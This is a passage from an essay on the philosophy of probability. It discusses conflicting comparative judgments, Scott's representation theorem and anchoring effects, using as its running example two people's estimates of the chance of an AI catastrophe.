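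His comparisons may also conflict. Suppose he tells one friend that catastrophe is likelier than heads, and another that survival is likelier than tails. No probabilities can fit both judgments, because those of catastrophe and survival must add up to 1, as must those of heads and tails. The logician Dana Scott showed in 1964 that if a person's comparisons never conflict in this general way and also meet a few simple conditions, some probability function matches them. De Finetti had hoped that weaker conditions would be enough, but a counterexample with only five possibilities proved him wrong in 1959. Even a small set of judgments can therefore conflict when each one looks reasonable on its own. Interpreting comparisons, like interpreting behavior, sometimes requires deciding which of a person's mistakes to overlook.

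Familiar chances aren't a neutral yardstick either, since college graduates gave much lower estimates of existential risk from AI when they saw the odds of improbable events. Someone might stop at 5% if they start with lightning strikes and work up, but at 30% if they start with coin tosses and work down. If Ben's comparisons depended that much on where we began, that would show he hadn't made up his mind, and the set that represents him would have to include both figures.

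Anna and Ben could still differ clearly. Anna might be confident that catastrophe is less likely than six heads in six coin tosses (1.6%), while Ben is just as confident that it is more likely than two heads in two (25%). An interpretivist who starts from behavior would treat these as two more remarks to explain by credences and motives together. A comparativist would say that the judgments behind the remarks make Ben more worried than Anna, even if neither ever mentions AI to anyone.
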